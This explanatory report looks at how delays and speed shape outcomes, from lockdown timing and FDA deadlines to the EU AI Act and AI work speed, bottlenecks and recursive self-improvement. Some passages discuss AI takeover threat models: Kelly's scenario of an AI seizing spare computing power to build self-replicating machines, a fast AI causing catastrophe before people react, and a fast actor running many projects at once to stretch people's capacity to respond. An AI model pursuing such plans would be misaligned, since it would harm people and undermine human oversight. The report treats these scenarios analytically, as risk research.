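Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, estimated how many cases and deaths earlier social distancing would have prevented. They fitted a model of transmission to reported cases, deaths and travel in 3,142 counties to estimate how transmission fell once distancing began around March 15. They then ran the model again with the same fall starting one or two weeks sooner. Lab Manager's *59,000 US Lives May Have Been Saved If Social Distancing Were Implemented* reports that, by May 3, starting a week earlier would have prevented 601,667 confirmed cases and 32,335 deaths, and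 starting two weeks earlier would have prevented 1,041,261 cases and 59,351 deaths. Those are about half and nine-tenths of the roughly 65,000 deaths the country had recorded by then.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* describes a similar simulation for England. Moving the measures forward by a week cut confirmed cases by 74 percent, from 158,339 to 40,947, and moving them forward by two weeks cut them to 10,494. Both results match an epidemic that doubles about every 3.6 days:

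2^(7 ÷ 3.6) = 3.8

Each week of delay therefore multiplied the number of cases by nearly four. When cases grow this way, a second week of delay adds more of them than the first.

The simulations assume that people would have complied just as well a week earlier, when fewer were frightened, and that officials could have decided by then. Pei and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications but point out that countries such as South Korea and New Zealand did act in early March. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of an early draft, objects that the model lumps all the measures together and that its results apply mostly to densely populated cities.

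Comparisons of places that acted at different times show less dramatic effects. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of an order had only a modest effect on how soon cases and deaths peaked, except in places that acted late, which took markedly longer to peak. But the date of a peak is a poor measure of how many people died before it. Earlier action very probably saved lives, though estimates of how many depend on assumptions nobody can check.

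Democracies may have moved somewhat later than other countries. Sebhatu and colleagues compared when countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted measures such as school closures. The strongest democracies were slower to begin but more likely to follow nearby countries, and all the countries were strongly influenced in their timing by what other governments had already done. Copying a neighbor helps a government recognize a problem and decide faster, but it also spreads the neighbor's mistakes. Nearly all the countries in the study were democracies, so it can't show how dictatorships compare.

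### Approving drugs before a deadline

Drug regulators can do great harm by approving a dangerous drug too soon, but waiting too long keeps useful drugs from patients. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the FDA was too slow. In 1992 Congress let the agency collect fees from drug companies in return for quicker decisions, and the FDA now aims to review urgent drugs in six months and most others in ten.

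Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems later. Of 97 such drugs, 14 percent were later withdrawn or given a severe warning, compared with 3 percent of 216 others. The FDA found errors in the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but said the agency had missed many itself. After his corrections, the rates were 15 percent of 88 deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others.

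The FDA published its own count for the same two groups:

| | Deadline approvals (88) | Other approvals (226) | Chance of a gap this large if the groups did not really differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.7% | 2.7% | 19% |
| New boxed warning, the most serious kind | 11.4% | 8.4% | 39.5% |

The agency counted withdrawals and warnings separately, which makes each gap harder to tell from chance, but its lists name the drugs, so anyone can combine the two counts. Counting each drug once, 13 of the 88 deadline drugs had a problem, or 15 percent, as Carpenter found. Among drugs approved at other times, 23 had a problem, or 10 percent, while Carpenter's 5 percent implies about 11. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about this second group. Seven of the 23 are antidepressants or antipsychotics that received warnings in 2005 and 2006, when the FDA was adding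 them to whole classes of drugs. Such warnings are poor evidence of how carefully reviewers examined any one drug, but the same is true of the warnings on some deadline drugs, such as the diabetes treatments Avandia and Actos.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) uses a longer run of data and finds that drug approvals pile up just before deadlines and are linked to more withdrawals, warnings and safety alerts. Its records of advisory committees suggest that reviewers who run out of time cut short the final discussions about labels and risks. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) replies that this analysis contains errors and leaves out obvious alternative causes. For example, reviewers may approve clear cases early and use all the available time on doubtful ones, so drugs approved near the deadline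 would be riskier however long the review lasted.

The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that deadlines do some harm. It also concerns running out of time, which is different from deciding quickly. A drug approved two months before its deadline was reviewed faster than one approved on the last day, and was less likely to cause problems, according to Carpenter's figures.

Carpenter and colleagues also explain why an agency might hurry even when it shouldn't. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and Congress can punish it by cutting funds, while the damage from a bad decision is uncertain and takes years to appear. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999 after a 5.9-month review, and the drug left the market in September 2004.

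### The EU AI Act from 2021 to 2028

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, has gone through every kind of lag. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 21, 2021 | European Commission proposes the Act |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
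| December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on a text |
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2, 2025 | First bans apply, for example on social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose AI models |
| November 19, 2025 | Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| July 27, 2026 | The postponement enters into force |
| August 2, 2026 | Commission can fine makers of general-purpose models; original start of most high-risk duties |
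| December 2, 2026 | New ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys |

The EU's AI Act came into force 39 months after the Commission proposed it. Lawmakers had planned another 24 months before most high-risk duties began, to give companies and authorities time to prepare. That period is now 40 months for uses such as hiring and 48 months for AI in regulated products. Hiring software will therefore come under these duties more than six and a half years after the proposal.

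Lawmakers postponed the rules because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*). The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when these were ready, but in May 2026 Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, published on November 20, 2026, gives the same dates and advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

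The preparation remains unfinished. In October 2026 a legal consultant told a conference in Baku that EU member states were still setting up their authorities, according to Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that Germany has since named its telecommunications and energy regulator as the main supervisor.

The slow passage of the EU's AI Act had one advantage. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the Act was proposed, while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they added duties for the makers of general-purpose models. A law passed in early 2022 would probably have needed amending soon afterwards. The duties still began 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year after that.

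The same institutions passed the postponement in just over eight months. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the proposal to November 19, 2025. Like the FDA's reviewers, the lawmakers finished just before a deadline, and the law took effect six days before the postponed duties would have begun. The lawmakers were also relaxing an existing law, which is easier than agreeing on a new one.

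The wait will be longer for some high-risk systems, because those already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, also has up to four months to say whether it will grant a national authority's request to act against a system that only the office supervises.

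## How much faster than a person can an AI system work?

The safeguard argument assumes that AI systems can work much faster than the people who now staff organizations. The largest estimates, of 10,000 times or more, come from comparing computer hardware with the brain. Measured speedups for current systems are smaller, ranging from hundreds of times faster at producing text to several times faster at finishing a programming task.

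### A mind ten thousand times faster

Suppose one of Bostrom's speed superintelligences runs 10,000 times faster than a person. It would do a year of full-time work, about 2,000 hours, in 12 minutes, and read the 60,000-word report from the earlier section in 1.5 seconds instead of 4.2 hours. It would be no cleverer than a person, so it couldn't solve a problem that no person could solve even with unlimited time.

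The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. The 28 days that the heater company's complaints waited for a decision would feel like almost 770 years. In *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom suggests that a fast mind might cope with this partly by being tiny or by living in a virtual world. A tiny body helps because a finger a hundredth as long, moving at the same speed, finishes its movement in a hundredth of the time.

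Bostrom's case that hardware permits such speeds rests on two comparisons. Electronic components can switch about ten million times faster than neurons, and they can send signals to one another about two million times faster. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turns the switching comparison into an estimate of thinking speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Taking one billion for the transistors, and allowing a thousand transistor operations, one after another, for each firing of a neuron:

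1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

The allowance of a thousand is a guess, though the page calls it generous. It covers only the signal a neuron sends, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. Nobody knows how many steps that computation takes, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it took well over a thousand in a row.

AISafety.info's *Will AI be able to think faster than humans?* considers a computer program that emulates a human brain. Such a program could do millennia of research in a day, and an AI system that thought this fast could cause a catastrophe while people were "almost frozen in time". The page acknowledges that advanced AI probably won't resemble a sped-up brain, but the possibility of one suggests that such speeds are attainable. The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy of emulated people. In the book, a faster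 emulation needs more hardware, so an employer with a fixed number of computers can run one fast worker or several slow ones.

All these arguments concern what physics allows. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and current AI systems work differently, so their speed has to be measured.

### Faster work, more copies and no breaks

When people say that AI is fast, they may mean that one system works quickly, that many copies work at once, or that the system never stops for the night. These have different effects on the heater investigation from the section on larger organizations, which takes one person 320 hours of reading and then 80 hours of diagnosis:

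| Change | Hours of work, start to finish | Calendar time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person, 40 hours a week | 400 | 10 weeks |
| Same speed, no breaks | 400 | 2.4 weeks |
| Ten copies, 40 hours a week | 112 | 2.8 weeks |
| Ten times the speed, 40 hours a week | 40 | 1 week |
| All three | 11.2 | 11.2 hours |

Running more copies of an AI system, like adding staff, shortens only the reading. Working without breaks shortens every step, but by a factor of at most 4.2, because a week has 168 hours and a standard working week has 40. Raising the system's speed has no such limit.

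Grace argues in *Superintelligence 5* that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group on any task. A group might still have an advantage because its members bring different knowledge and approaches, but she thinks a single fast system could try different approaches one after another.

### How fast current models write

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An English token averages about 0.75 words, so a model that generates 100 tokens a second writes:

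100 × 0.75 × 60 = 4,500 words a minute

That is about 87 times the average typing speed of 52 words a minute. Actual speeds vary widely, even for the same model. In May 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, on the unusually large chips made by Cerebras. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the model generated 981 tokens a second, 6.7 times as many as on the fastest cloud service using graphics processors (GPUs), the usual chips for AI, and 23 times as many as on the median service.

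Amazon claims a higher speed for Ergo, its own programming model. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, a Czech news report, says that Ergo generates over 400 tokens a second on Amazon's Trainium3 chip and up to 2,200 with a second chip added. Amazon calls the higher figure a record for models of its class. The faster system has been available since December 1, 2026, but only to a limited group of customers.

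| Model and hardware | Tokens a second | Times typing speed | Time to write 60,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6, median service | 43 | 37 | 31 minutes |
| Kimi K2.6, fastest GPU service | 146 | 127 | 9 minutes |
| Ergo, Trainium3 | 400 | 346 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Kimi K2.6, Cerebras | 981 | 849 | 82 seconds |
| Ergo, Trainium3 with the second chip | 2,200 | 1,904 | 36 seconds |

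The Amazon figures are the company's own. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, is also selling fast hardware. In August it published the first third-party benchmark of its Groq 3 LPX system and said that racks were already in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

### Why sharing a chip slows each user

To generate each token, a chip has to load all of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. According to Computertrends, speed is therefore limited mainly by how fast data can be moved from memory. Amazon's second chip is faster because its memory is on the chip itself. It only writes the response, while Trainium3 still reads the user's request.

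Loading the weights for one user's token would be wasteful, so companies usually run many users' requests together. The chip loads the weights once and uses them to work out the next token for everyone. Suppose that loading takes 5 milliseconds and the arithmetic for each user takes another 0.1:

| Users | Milliseconds per token | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
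| 1 | 5.1 | 196 | 196 |
| 10 | 6 | 167 | 1,667 |
| 100 | 15 | 67 | 6,667 |
| 400 | 45 | 22 | 8,889 |

Serving a hundred users instead of one gives the chip 34 times the throughput but cuts each user's speed to a third. Real chips do some of this work at the same time, so the numbers differ, but the trade-off remains. A company with a fixed number of chips can have a few fast AI workers or many slow ones, much as Hanson imagined. Fast workers are currently expensive because each takes up a chip that could have served many others.

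The number of copies of an AI system that the world's chips can run is growing quickly. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index for the research organization Epoch AI that estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once, based on its memory and communication as well as its arithmetic. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch found that the combined capacity of all AI chips sold so far grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their peak arithmetic grew only 2.6 times. The index estimates theoretical capacity, and in a test with a newer Kimi model, one leading chip reached about half of its estimate. Epoch expects growth to slow.

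### Why output speed is not thinking speed

A model's output speed measures how quickly it writes, but the model may do much of its work before it starts the answer. Artificial Analysis also timed a typical programming request to Kimi K2.6, with 10,000 tokens to read and 500 to write. According to *Cerebras Wafer-Scale Chip Shatters Speed Records for Trillion-Parameter AI Models*, the full response took 5.6 seconds on Cerebras and 163.7 seconds on the developer's own service. At 981 tokens a second, Cerebras takes about half a second to write the answer, so it spent about five seconds reading the request and reasoning.

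A person would need roughly 39 minutes to read and type the same amount of ordinary prose, so the same model was about 415 times faster on one service and 14 times faster on the other. Neither figure includes the time the person would spend thinking or measures the quality of the answer. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning to reach a conclusion that an expert sees immediately, and it may have to start again when an attempt fails.

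AI's measured speed advantage on finished work is smaller than its output speed suggests. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has timed people on a wide range of programming and research tasks and gives AI agents the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically "several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete successfully. METR attributes this partly to faster writing but largely to agents taking fewer steps, since they often write a program correctly in one go and need to look up less. METR gives no exact times, because they depend heavily on which company runs the model and how.

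### What METR's time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, fits a curve to the model's chance of success on tasks of different lengths, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 percent. People often mistake this measure, METR's best known, for a measure of how fast the model works.

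A model with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, but it may finish in 20 minutes. METR says plainly that the horizon is not the length of time an agent can act alone, but even AI companies can be imprecise about this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, says METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, "could work for 'at least' 16 hours".

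The time horizon indicates how much serial work a model can do. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them. A typical long task is debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals another problem.

The numbers are also imprecise. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the uncertainty range is from under two hours to over 20. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen. METR's human times come from people new to the project, and someone who knows it well would be faster.

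Working out how much time a model saves requires more information, such as how long people spend checking its work. A simple version, for someone who gives a task to a model and does it personally if the model fails, is:

expected time = model's time + checking time + chance of failure × person's time

Suppose a model does a four-hour task in one hour with a 50 percent chance of success, and a person needs an hour to check the result. If the person does the task whenever the model fails, the expected time is 1 + 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 hours. The model saves no time, although the person is free for one of those hours. If the model worked instantly, the total would still be three hours. At the original speed but with a 98 percent chance of success, it would be just over two hours. For tasks like this, reliability and easy checking matter more than a model's speed.

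### 535,496 lines in 11 days

The most detailed public account of AI doing a large job quickly is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, and wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents some common kinds of memory error. Anthropic's Claude translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. By that estimate, Claude was about 33 times faster in calendar time.

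Sumner works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun, so he had reason to present its model favorably. But the code is public, and an outside tally, *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, also finds about a million lines of new Rust. His estimate of a year is harder to check. It could be low, since The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* notes that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years.

Much of the speed came from running many copies at once. At the peak Sumner ran about 64, in groups where one wrote code, two looked for mistakes and a fourth made corrections. Together they produced 690 million tokens, which would have taken one copy 80 days at a steady 100 tokens a second. Over the 11 days, they averaged about 726 tokens a second, or 11 for each of 64 copies. Even if only half of them were running on average, each produced just 23 a second, so the copies must have spent much of their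 time on something other than writing.

According to Sumner's log, Claude added almost 800,000 lines on May 4, the first full day, but none of the code worked yet. Over the next ten days, the copies fixed about 16,000 errors that kept the program from compiling, got it to start without crashing, and got all its tests to pass. A slow disk froze the machine for minutes at a time, the machine ran out of space and crashed several times, and some copies undid one another's work. Even if the copies had written the first draft instantly, the job would still have taken about ten days.

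The task also suited AI unusually well. Claude had a working program to translate, with 1,448 files that different copies of Claude could handle separately, and an existing set of tests with more than a million checks. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for problems and correcting his instructions. The port caused 19 known new bugs, all since fixed. Anthropic's programming tool began using the new version in June. When Sumner published his account on July 8, eight weeks after adopting the code, the new version had not yet been generally released.

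### Other tasks

Anthropic also reports a speed-up of about 52 times on a test that it runs with each new model, but this measures how much faster Claude made a program run, not how much faster Claude worked. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that it is not a real-world training speed-up.

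Other examples from Anthropic do concern elapsed time. In one, Claude took about two hours to find out why an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which would normally have taken two to three days. If those are eight-hour days, Claude was 8 to 12 times faster. In another, two researchers worked for about a week on an open problem in AI safety and closed 23 percent of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent, but they worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people combined. Here the agents did better by working far more hours, which copies running in parallel could do without taking months.

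Amazon makes a similar claim about chip design. Its agents ran hundreds of experiments at once, and Computertrends reports that they did in about a week what had taken engineers months. Companies choose which successes to publish, so these examples are poor evidence of how AI performs on average.

In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to distrust people's estimates of their own gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure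 was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's research.

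## What holds back an actor that thinks faster than the world moves?

A slow disk sometimes held up Claude's translation of Bun. An organization that thought a hundred times faster would run into similar delays throughout its work. Concrete would still take as long to set and ships as long to cross the Pacific, and courts would keep the same schedules. Faster thinking does little to shorten a plan that consists mostly of waiting, so others would have almost as long to respond to it.

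### Thinking and waiting

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, made a well-known version of this argument in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium. He was responding to a scenario in which an AI system takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how to design proteins in a few hours more. It then orders proteins from a dozen laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers the parts of a tiny machine that can build better machines. Even in this scenario, the AI spends more time waiting for the delivery than thinking.

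Kelly accepts that machines will probably become smarter than people, but he objects to the belief that intelligence alone solves problems, which he calls thinkism. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading everything biologists have published, because the necessary experiments haven't been done, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. A computer can run a simulated cell faster than a real one, but someone has to check the simulation against real cells, which run at their normal speed.

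Later results partly contradict his protein example. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. But it had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment over about fifty years.

Amdahl's law, which the section on larger organizations derived, gives the size of the effect. Take a project that lasts a year, in which people spend part of the time thinking and the rest waiting for something that thought can't hurry. The table shows how long it takes when only the thinking speeds up:

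| Share of the year spent thinking | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 40 days | 7 days | 4 days |
| 80% | 102 days | 76 days | 73 days |
| 50% | 201 days | 184 days | 183 days |
| 20% | 299 days | 293 days | 292 days |

If a one-year project is 80 percent thinking and 20 percent waiting, thinking a hundred times faster cuts it to 76 days. If it is half thinking and half waiting, it still takes about six months. After the hundredfold speed-up, even infinitely fast thinking would save the first project only three more days, while halving its waiting time would save 36.

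Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the same reasoning to whole economies in 2017, arguing that growth may depend on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve. Suppose every task is essential and machines take over nine-tenths of them at no cost. Workers can then all move to the last tenth, and output rises tenfold. After that, output grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks.

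### Bombs and vaccines

Grace notes that the Manhattan Project still took years with von Neumann working on it. She thinks it plausible that the project would have taken twice as many person-years without certain people, but the most likely candidates did more managing than science. Near the end, a better physicist could have saved little time on the uranium bomb, because by early May 1945 it was ready except for its uranium. The factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not supply enough until late July.

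In medicine, waiting can take up nearly the whole project. Moderna settled on the design of its coronavirus vaccine on January 13, 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. A system that designed the vaccine in a second would have saved only those few days. US regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18, 340 days after Moderna settled on the design. The largest trial had 30,000 volunteers, and the company had to wait until enough of them caught the disease to compare the vaccinated volunteers with the unvaccinated ones.

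*AI After Drug Development* starts from the same observation, that a shortage of drug candidates isn't what holds up new treatments. It is an interview with Mahajan, who works for a company that uses AI to develop cancer therapies. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that trials wouldn't become a formality even if AI designed very good drugs. Besides confirming that a drug works, trials produce data about the disease and how the drug acts on it, which researchers need to design the next drug. Even if an AI system predicted with certainty that its drug was safe, regulators and patients would have no reason to share that certainty until they had seen the trial results.

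### Waiting for other people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people and institutions cause much of the delay between a new AI method and its effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on their paper, Narayanan separates four stages: researchers invent a method, such as the language model; companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor; some people adopt the product early; and eventually organizations and laws adapt to it. In a guide to the paper, published in their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor write that each stage has its own speed limits. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems this causes have become obvious.

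They conclude that a system can't escape these limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside it. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Narayanan and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, gives the example of self-driving cars. Developers have to wait while the cars meet real traffic and make mistakes, and people may not want to be the test subjects. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the wait also slows the early stages of development, because developers need feedback from the later stages to make progress.

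*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes the claims that AI progress has strict speed limits and that advanced AI will spread slowly. Part of the disagreement is about when an AI system needs other people's cooperation. A company that sells a medical AI system needs hospitals to buy it, doctors to trust it and insurers to pay for it, but an actor that wants to disable a power grid doesn't need anyone to adopt anything. So slow adoption is better evidence about when AI will transform the economy than about how fast a hostile system could do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that people can keep hostile systems under control by limiting what the systems are allowed to do.

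### Ways to shorten the wait

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of waiting, but a better plan can reduce it. The Manhattan Project's managers had treated their methods of enriching uranium as rivals. In 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bombs, pointed out that one method could feed partly enriched uranium to the others, which would produce enough for a bomb sooner. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later said that overlooking this was one of his main regrets. Thinking of it a year earlier might have shortened the wait.

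The heater company could save time in several ways. Suppose one of 16 parts causes the overheating, and a heater with the faulty part fails only after running for a week.

| Method | Time to find the part | Heaters running at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace one part at a time | About 8 weeks on average | 1 |
| Replace half of the suspect parts each time | 4 weeks | 1 |
| Replace a different half of the parts in each heater | 1 week | 4 |

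Replacing half of the suspect parts each week rules out half of them, whether or not the heater fails again. With four heaters tested at once, the engineer can replace a different half of the parts in each, so that every part has its own pattern of replacements and the pattern of failures identifies the faulty one. Both methods require better thinking rather than faster thinking, and the second also requires three more heaters. To get an answer in less than a week, the engineer would need a harsher test that makes heaters fail sooner, or a simulation accurate enough to replace the test.

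AI researchers have made similar savings in choosing a model's training settings, as AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes. Trying every combination used to take thousands of full training runs, but newer methods use early results to pick the next trial and often cut the computing needed tenfold or more. Such savings are largest where people have been experimenting wastefully. Grace also lists tasks on which more intelligence may gain little. For example, forecasters can't predict a chaotic system such as the weather much further ahead, however clever they are.

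A fast actor can also do other things while it waits. In the project with 80 percent thinking, a hundredfold speed-up leaves about three days of thought spread over 76 days. The actor could run about 25 such projects at once, as long as they did not need the same laboratory or the same official. Each project would still take 76 days, so others would have that long to respond to any one of them, but they would have 25 to watch. The actor could also plan in advance for every result an experiment might give, so it never had to pause between steps.

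### Does AI research speed itself up?

AI research is largely digital, and its product is better AI. If AI systems speed it up, the better systems that result could speed it up further. Bostrom describes this with an equation that *Superintelligence 6*, Grace's notes on a later chapter of his book, summarizes:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort people and machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects the effort to grow quickly once the system does most of the work itself. Grace, who found his chapter's case for a fast transition weak, shows how little a feedback loop can do before then. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster and its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, they save 0.05 percent of their time, so the next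 improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the loop is now. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it happens when three quantities multiply to more than one:

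- The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Efficiency rises when researchers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
- The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, for each unit of efficiency on a natural logarithmic scale. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points.
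- The effect of capability on research is how much each extra index point increases research effort. It has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent, for the acceleration to sustain itself.

The effect of capability on research is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Spread over 16 points, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers later reported comes to 9 percent a point:

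1.09^16 ≈ 4

At 15 percent per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the return would be only about 4 percent per point. The calculation also pairs a survey about Claude Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model.

However, the return may have risen over time, which the average wouldn't show. If each of the first eight points had added 3 percent and each of the last eight 15 percent, the total would still be just under fourfold, but the loop would be at the threshold today. Cunningham and colleagues say the return has probably been increasing and their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Anthropic says AI is already speeding up its own development, but that fully autonomous self-improvement has not arrived and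 is not inevitable.

The speed of recent AI progress doesn't show whether that progress is amplifying itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration. Improvements that companies share can also make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single company is.

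Acceleration can also run out. If training a model requires two processes and AI speeds up only one, the slower process soon determines the total time, as the waiting does in the one-year project. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They add that some parts of the work are close to a natural limit, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the danger seriously but also warns that a feedback loop does not imply runaway growth.

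### Is computing capacity the limit?

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which takes chips and time. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to the final training of its products. If researchers thought a hundred times faster but had the same chips, they would have many more ideas than they could test.

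How much this matters depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if one input can't replace the other at all and grows as replacement becomes easier. Suppose that thinking and computing power start out equally important, and thinking then increases a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. Economists' standard formula gives these results:

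| Elasticity of substitution | Research output multiplied by |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on AI companies. In their main model, computing power and human thought substitute for each other easily, so a shortage of chips need not stop an acceleration. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, the estimate fell to about zero. Their data on wages and research computing power were limited, so their results leave almost every row of the table open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model from October 2026, covers when AI can replace human thinking in research but does not address this question.

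Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that a shortage of data could also slow AI's improvement of itself. AI companies depend on other people's decisions too, since they need land, electricity and permits for their data centers. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data center projects canceled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

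### Which fields wait the least?

Cunningham and colleagues think AI may accelerate first in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics, and much later elsewhere. The table below ranks fields by the share of work spent waiting. The ranking is a judgment, since these shares would be hard to measure.

| Field | What the work waits for | Likely gain from much faster thought |
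| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Almost nothing, if a computer can check the proof | Very large |
| Software | Test runs, then users who install it | Very large until release |
| Financial trading | Other traders willing to buy or sell | Large for small trades |
| Persuasion | People's time and attention | Large in total, small for each listener |
| AI research | Chips for experiments and training | Disputed |
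| Machines and electronics | Prototypes, suppliers and factories | Moderate |
| Drug development | Cells, patients and regulators | Small |
| Power plants and railways | Permits and construction | Small |
| Legislation | Hearings, negotiations and votes | Small |

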